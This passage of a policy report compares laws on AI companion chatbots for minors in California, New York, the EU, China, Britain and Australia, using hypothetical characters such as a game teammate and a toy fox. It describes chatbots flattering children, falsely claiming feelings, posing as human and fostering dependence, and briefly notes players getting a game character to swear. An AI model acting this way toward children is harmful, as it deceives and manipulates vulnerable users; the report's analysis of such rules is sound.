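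This looks like a drafting accident. TechNet, a trade association, had complained that the two laws set different standards for the same reminders, and deleting the older rule removed the conflict. From July, companies must repeat the notice "periodically during extended interactions", in language suited to a child, with no fixed interval. The six-month wait for the ban on claims of emotion probably matters more, since reminders may do little for children who already know they are talking to software.

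### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The final bill (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026) covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Unlike California's definition, it doesn't require that the system be able to meet social needs, so it covers more systems.

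Seven of the twelve features concern how the chatbot relates to the user. With a minor, it may not:

- suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions
- state or imply a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure
- present its output as personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions unprompted
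- use health information or personal matters that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings

Four others cover encouraging self-harm, drug abuse or disordered eating; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of safety; and sexually explicit material. The twelfth lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The law therefore bans particular outputs and leaves any general ban on "companionship" to later regulation.

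The bill changed a good deal after January. The first draft of the bill that Common Sense Media backed also barred a chatbot from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe itself. That rule would have barred the sentence "I'm a computer program, so I can't care about you", even though the drafters wanted children to know this. The draft also barred a chatbot from posing as any character. The final text bars only characters that are human, are alive or have human emotions, so a plainly mechanical robot with a name may be legal.

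Legislators also removed injured people's right to sue, along with a presumption that a chatbot had contributed to self-harm if it encouraged it. The final law is stricter in one respect, because it bans all flattery, while the draft banned only flattery that the chatbot put ahead of the user's safety. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A court can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

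Unlike California's defaults, these bans apply even if a parent consents. New York's earlier companion law also stays in force, so chatbots must still repeat every three hours that they aren't human.

### How a company finds out who is a child

Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a child. For apps, California will start with the device. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), this works as follows from January 2027:

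1. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks the account holder, who should be an adult or a child's parent, for the age of the person who will use it.
2. The system converts the answer into a bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range. The developer must rely on the bracket unless its own records clearly and convincingly show a different age.

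Before July 2027, owners of older devices must get a way to enter an age. The operating system doesn't have to verify the ages people enter, as Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* explains. A 14-year-old who sets up a phone alone can claim to be 30, and a family tablet sends apps the same age bracket whoever is using it. But a parent who enters a 9-year-old's true age does so once for every app on the device, before the child has a reason to lie to any of them.

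A chatbot opened in a web browser may get no signal. In that case, Adam's Law applies the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires a company to reasonably determine that a user is not a minor. The California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) sets a deadline of January 1, 2027, for the detailed rules.

Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) lists the May draft's methods for checking a user's age. A company could estimate age from biological or behavioral signals, such as a photograph of the user's face. It could check government identification or other verified information. It could also use cryptography that lets a trusted party confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing a name or birth date.

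Age estimates from faces are least useful near the 18th birthday. If an estimator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years, then with a cutoff of 18, about 31% of people who have just turned 17 would pass as adults, and 31% of those who have just turned 19 would fail. Raising the cutoff to 21 would let through only 2% of the 17-year-olds but turn away 84% of the 19-year-olds, who would then need to prove their age another way.

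The draft rules reject a user's own claim to be an adult. A child who wants the adult version has a reason to lie, and asking for a birth date doesn't prevent it. If New York's detailed age rules aren't ready, a company may accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) also gives little weight to self-declaration on its own but sees a use for it alongside other methods.

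Checking children's ages requires checking adults' ages too, so adults may have to provide a face scan or an identity document to keep using a chatbot, and any stored copy could leak. New York therefore requires companies to delete age data immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. Companies must also offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

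Privacy groups disagree about California's system. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) praised the draft rules for protecting both privacy and speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that age brackets endanger speech, privacy and security, and it fought a proposal to make every browser and website collect ages. Legislators removed that proposal and exempted open-source operating systems, according to ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026). IEEE's *California's Online Age Verification Bill* points out that sending apps an age bracket from the device exposes less personal information than a separate identity check by each company would.

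### Other states and the federal government

Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Hawaii's was the newest. Colorado's law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy its rules and California's. In most states, protections for minors begin only when the company knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. This standard gives companies an incentive to avoid learning users' ages.

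Other bills have failed. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state legislation, records that an Alabama bill died in 2026 and that an Arizona bill passed both houses but was vetoed.

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and have their chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they aren't human. The CHAT Act, introduced the same autumn, would require parental consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. In late October 2026, LaCasse still described the states as acting in place of the federal government.

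The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a service aimed at children under 13, or one that knows it has a user that young, collects the child's personal information. The act does not address flattery or pretended feelings, and it does not cover children 13 or older. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act and can also pursue deceptive business practices. In September 2025, as part of an inquiry mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, it ordered seven chatbot companies to provide information. The orders did not themselves prohibit anything.

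Congress could also override, or preempt, state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking advisers to draft a federal law that would replace many of them. The order exempted child-safety laws from the proposed replacement but didn't explicitly exempt them from the lawsuits. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's and New York's rules stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

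### One AI teammate, players aged 11 to 19

Suppose a studio adds Kit, an AI teammate, to the text chat of an online game. Maya (age 11), Jonas (15), and Priya (19) are on the same team, and everyone sees every message.

In California, the studio would first check whether Kit falls under the exemption for games, which covers a character that is part of a video game and can reply only about that game. The character must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on any other topic unrelated to the game. Kit would qualify if it called out enemy positions from a fixed list of lines, but not if it ran on a general language model and would chat about Jonas's school when he asked. Instructing the model to stick to the game may not be enough, since *Fortnite* players got Darth Vader to swear.

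If Kit is exempt, these laws don't require Kit to refer Jonas to a crisis line when he writes that he wants to die, and the studio may fear that a helpful answer would count as discussing self-harm. The game could probably avoid the problem by showing a fixed notice outside Kit's conversation.

The studio could also argue that Kit is not a companion chatbot, because it forgets every player after each match and so can't sustain a relationship. That argument might not work in California. FPF's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the state's definition, unlike the one in New York's 2025 law, doesn't mention retaining a user's history.

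If Kit is covered, the studio must either know the players' ages or treat everyone as a child. On a phone, the studio receives Maya's age bracket as "under 13" and Priya's as "18 and over". A game console may not send an age bracket, because the law covers computers, mobile devices and other "general purpose" devices.

Knowing every player's age wouldn't settle what Kit may write in a shared chat, because the rules protect each child user and a joke meant for Priya also reaches Maya. Neither state's law has a clause on group chats. If players' ages are spread evenly from 11 to 19 and the game forms teams of four at random, only about 0.2% of teams, or (2/9)⁴, would have nobody under 18, so the simplest solution is for Kit to follow the children's rules with everyone.

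In California, a company that protects everyone instead of checking ages can't change the parental default settings until it actually knows that a user is an adult. Priya would therefore lose Kit after an hour unless the studio confirmed her age. When Maya reaches her limit in the middle of a match, the studio must either remove Kit for the whole team or hide its messages from her while her teammates keep answering them.

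New York's law has no exemption for games. If Jonas lives there, the two states would treat the same behavior differently:

| What Kit does with Jonas | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a human soldier | Unclear whether the role counts as claiming to be human | Barred |
| Writes "Great shot!" | Allowed if it fits the context | Uncertain, because the law doesn't define flattery |
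| Says it is his friend | Not barred by name, but claiming a special understanding of him is | Barred |
| Asks, unprompted, if he feels sad | No specific ban | Barred |
| Recalls last week's family quarrel | Allowed only if a parent turns memory on | Barred, even if a parent agrees |

On a literal reading, a Darth Vader that talks through a language model would also be illegal for minors in New York, because he is a fictional character who is alive. A studio could avoid checking ages there by removing all twelve features for everyone. That would leave an openly mechanical Kit that gives tactical advice, which is probably most of what a team needs from it during a match.

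### Objections and supporters' replies

Companies complain most about not knowing what the laws prohibit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, in the report ABC News carried, that New York's broad categories leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In California, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that children vary too much for anyone to apply a standard of severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child". Because New York's penalties are $25,000 per violation, companies there will probably remove anything that might break the law, including harmless encouragement.

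Legislators addressed some of these objections. New York dropped the ban on pronouns, and its attorney general can issue rules that clarify the rest. California replaced a ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses, which opponents called subjective, with one on disproportionate praise. Evaluators still have to use judgment, but they can look for such praise in a transcript.

The Business Council argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's bill would keep minors from useful tools, and that students who can't afford a private tutor would lose most. The final law exempts chatbots used solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance, if they can't respond on other topics. A reading tutor might qualify, but one that acts like a teacher could also imply a professional relationship or an authority role. The law would almost certainly bar Reut,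 the hurt friend in Lilo.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, acknowledged the opposition from tech and business groups. But he said lawmakers must regulate chatbot developers to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, whose family blames ChatGPT.

The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, says more than 20 organizations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners support the bill.

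Good evidence supports some of the bans, including those on flattery, which warnings do little to counter. New York's limit on memory is harder to defend because it has no exception for safety. If a chatbot learned on Monday that a teenager was suicidal, it apparently couldn't use that knowledge on Wednesday. California's law accounts for this case.

Free speech is the least settled issue. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argue that a state can restrict an AI that operates on its own, because the software has no right to free speech. They cite a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection may weaken as a system makes more of the choices itself. They also acknowledge that people who carefully craft an AI's output may be expressing their own ideas through it.

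A game studio could make that argument about Kit's personality. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games are protected speech and struck down a California law against selling violent ones to minors. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling may not apply to chatbots, because most of what they tell children is not pornography.

TechNet argued that limits of one hour per session and two hours per day might suit some products but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. Companies also object to following a different law in each state. California does accept risk assessments and audits that a company completed under another law, if their scope is similar. Supporters can also reply that states are acting because Congress hasn't. A company that wants a single product for the whole country can build it to the strictest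 rules, but then New York's law would also determine how the company's chatbot talks to children in states like Ohio.

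## Rules in Europe, China, Britain and Australia

A company that also sells its chatbot abroad must follow more rules. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has required AI systems to identify themselves as AI, and it is debating limits on artificial friendship. China has banned some artificial relationships for minors since July 15. Britain and Australia regulate AI characters mainly through laws on harmful online content.

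### Telling European children that it is an AI

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name must design it so that people know they are talking with an AI. This applies to companies based outside the EU and to products that were on sale before August. A toy maker that sells a bear under its own name has this duty even if the bear runs on another company's model. Systems that serve only scientific research are exempt, so psychologists can still test whether children notice an undisclosed AI peer.

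The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as telling people they are interacting with AI. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its guidelines don't bind the courts. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and children must be able to understand it. A sentence in a manual or the terms of use isn't enough, and neither is calling the character an "assistant" or saying only that it uses a language model. A special sound can help but can't replace words. If the only notice about Mina's fox is on its box, the fox will probably have to start telling her aloud that it is an AI.

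One clear notice is usually enough for adults. For children and for AI companions, the Commission expects repeated reminders, though it sets no interval. It also wants children to receive the information gradually, so that they remember it. A character must say that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it. Each new person must also get a notice, so when Dev joins the group chat on Thursday, Robin's maker has to make sure he gets one, even if Ana, Ben and Chidi got theirs on Monday.

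A company can leave out the notice if a reasonably attentive member of its likely audience would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. If that audience includes children, the company has to assume less knowledge. California's "reasonable person" test doesn't explicitly include this adjustment. The Commission's example is computer-controlled characters in a single-player game, which need no notice as long as even vulnerable players can tell that no other person is taking part. Kit, the AI teammate in a multiplayer game, would need a notice.

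These rules require only an identity disclosure, so Mina's fox could say it is an AI and then tell her it is sad.

The Commission's AI Office enforces the duty when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities handle most other products, including toys that run on another company's model, and anyone can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a toy maker with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000.

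An amending law changed some of the AI Act's dates in July 2026. It gave companies until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to the output of existing generative systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that this delay does not apply to the duty to tell users they are talking with an AI.

### Exploiting a child's age

Since February 2, 2025, the AI Act has also banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, according to 5Rights Foundation's *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*. To be banned, a system must also distort a person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A product is illegal only if it meets every condition, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

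The law firm Wiggin quotes two of the Commission's examples: a toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges, and a game that analyzes children's behavior and gives them unpredictable rewards to keep them playing. But Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* also lists what the Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm, including companions designed to increase engagement without manipulation or deception. A fox that falsely says it missed a child is arguably deceiving her. A regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely, which would be difficult because little research has followed children over time.

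Fines for breaking this ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Italy imposed the best-known European penalty against a companion app, a €5 million fine on Replika's maker, under data protection law.

The AI Act also bans emotion recognition in schools, with narrow exceptions. An AI classmate is therefore not allowed to judge a pupil's mood from their face or voice. It can still respond to what the pupil types, because the act's definition of emotion recognition covers only biometric data, such as facial expressions.

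The EU adopted a new toy safety regulation in late 2025. It will require toy makers to consider whether internet-connected toys could harm children's mental health, but only from August 2030.

### A European limit on artificial friends

On September 17, 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act. Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026) reports that companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and that general chatbots would have the same duty. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

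Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company can test for harm that may only appear over time. Today's short tests with simulated children can't detect such harm. A regulator could still look for features with an obvious purpose, such as a message saying that the character misses the child. New York's list of banned features is easier to check than a ban on causing dependency, but a company can invent a feature that isn't on the list.

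The proposal would also bar children under 13 from having social media accounts and limit those aged 13 to 15 to "mini accounts" that a guardian supervises, according to McNeil and Chan (2026), in *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13*. Prada (2026), in *The EU Wants Age Verification for Online Games*, reports that certain online games would have to check ages too. McNeil and Chan quote an adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, who objects that the plan "merely delays" children's exposure and leaves the platforms' business model alone. The member states still have to debate and vote on the proposal, which could take years.

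In November the Commission also proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law with nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that it would let users switch off addictive features and would ban the sale of loot boxes (paid prizes with unknown contents) to minors. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the act's ideas but question its scope and coherence. They leave open whether it would protect people well when they deal with AI agents.

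### China's rules on emotional AI

Five Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services in April 2026, and Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that they took effect on July 15. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

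The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational products are exempt if they don't provide such interaction. Alice and Bob would probably be exempt because they kept to mathematics, but an AI classmate that also comforted a pupil after a bad day might not be.

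In China, companies may not offer minors a virtual relative, partner or any other virtual intimate relationship. For other emotional services, a child under 14 needs the consent of a parent or guardian. Neither friends nor classmates appear in the text. On a plain reading, a 15-year-old can have an AI friend without a parent's consent, but not a virtual older sister like Meta's "Big sis Billie".

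The measures also ban flattery that makes users dependent and damages their real relationships. A company may not design a service to replace social contact or make people addicted. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

The company must tell every user that they are talking with an AI. If it notices signs of dependence, it must repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that this reminder could hurt those same users. The company must also remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, which seems less likely to upset anyone.

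Companies must identify minors while protecting their privacy, switch them to a "minor mode" or take other required steps, and let users contest a mistake. The mode must offer time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Unlike Adam's Law in California, the measures make no exception when this would endanger a child.

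In China, users can copy and delete their chats. Companies generally may not give the chats to a third party without clear consent, so a sale like Character.AI's would be harder there. Companies must also file a safety assessment when they launch a service and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) that applies only when someone's life or health has suffered. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much bigger threat to a popular app.

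The measures also encourage companies to develop emotional AI for the care of children and older people. They ban content that goes against "core socialist values", so the rules that protect children from manipulation also restrict what an AI friend can say about politics.

Some Chinese scholars want more precise rules. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures define key concepts loosely, leave it unclear which companies have which duties, and use too simple a criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They propose considering a user's mental state as well, but this would require companies to collect very sensitive information.

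### Britain and Australia

Parliament wrote Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly for social media, search engines and pornography sites. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained that the act also covers chatbots that search the web and services where users share chatbots they have made, such as Character.AI. A chatbot falls outside the act if it talks with only one person, doesn't search multiple websites and can't produce pornography. Many talking toys probably meet all three conditions.

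Since July 2025, services covered by the act that children are likely to use have had to protect them from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February 2026 the government promised to apply the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That change alone would not stop chatbots from flattering children or pretending to love them, because neither is illegal.

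Britain's data protection regulator enforces a separate code on children's privacy, which covers connected toys and online games. Under the code, companies should not nudge children into giving unnecessary personal data. A toy that keeps asking about family quarrels might break this rule.

Australia has rules specifically for AI companions. Industry groups drafted codes on age-restricted material, and the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered them in September 2025. The codes' rules for companion chatbots took effect in March 2026. Companies must prevent their companions from having sexually explicit conversations with children or encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. They must check users' ages if the companion could produce such material. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. In October 2025, before the rules took effect, the commissioner ordered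 four companion companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they protect children.

The Australian codes regulate harmful material rather than attachment, so a companion could probably chat with a 12-year-old about football for five hours without breaking them. Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms, but the law excludes services that are mainly for games or messaging. Britain has announced a ban for under-16s too, and LaCasse names it as a precedent for the European proposal in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*.

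### Four approaches to the same character

| | European Union | China | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is an AI | Required at first contact, in a form children understand | Required, and repeated if the user seems dependent | Not a general duty under the Online Safety Act | Not the focus of the codes |
| Limits on relationships | Only if exploitation is likely to cause significant harm; KIDS Act would add more | No virtual relatives or partners for minors | No specific limit | No sexually explicit talk with children |
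| Age checks | None for chatbots in general under the AI Act; KIDS Act would add some | Companies must identify minors | Required for some harmful content | Required if a companion could produce restricted material |
| Games and group chats | Each person needs a notice, except in some single-player games | No exemption for games and no rule for groups | Mainly services where users can reach each other | Depends on the type of service and its content |

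If Robin joined the four 12-year-olds' group chat in the EU, each child would get a notice. In China, each child would need a guardian's consent if Robin offered continuing emotional support. If Dev's parents refused, the company would have to stop Robin from talking with Dev while it chatted with the other three. The measures contain no guidance on how to do this.

In Britain, the act would cover the chat app because the children can message each other, but it might not cover a toy with the same character. It is less clear whether the act would cover Robin's own messages if the app's operator runs Robin, because the act mainly regulates what users post.

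Robin might also take Ana's side in every quarrel with the others. Of the rules now in force in these four places, only China's ban on excessive flattery clearly covers this, and only if Ana becomes dependent on Robin and her friendships suffer.
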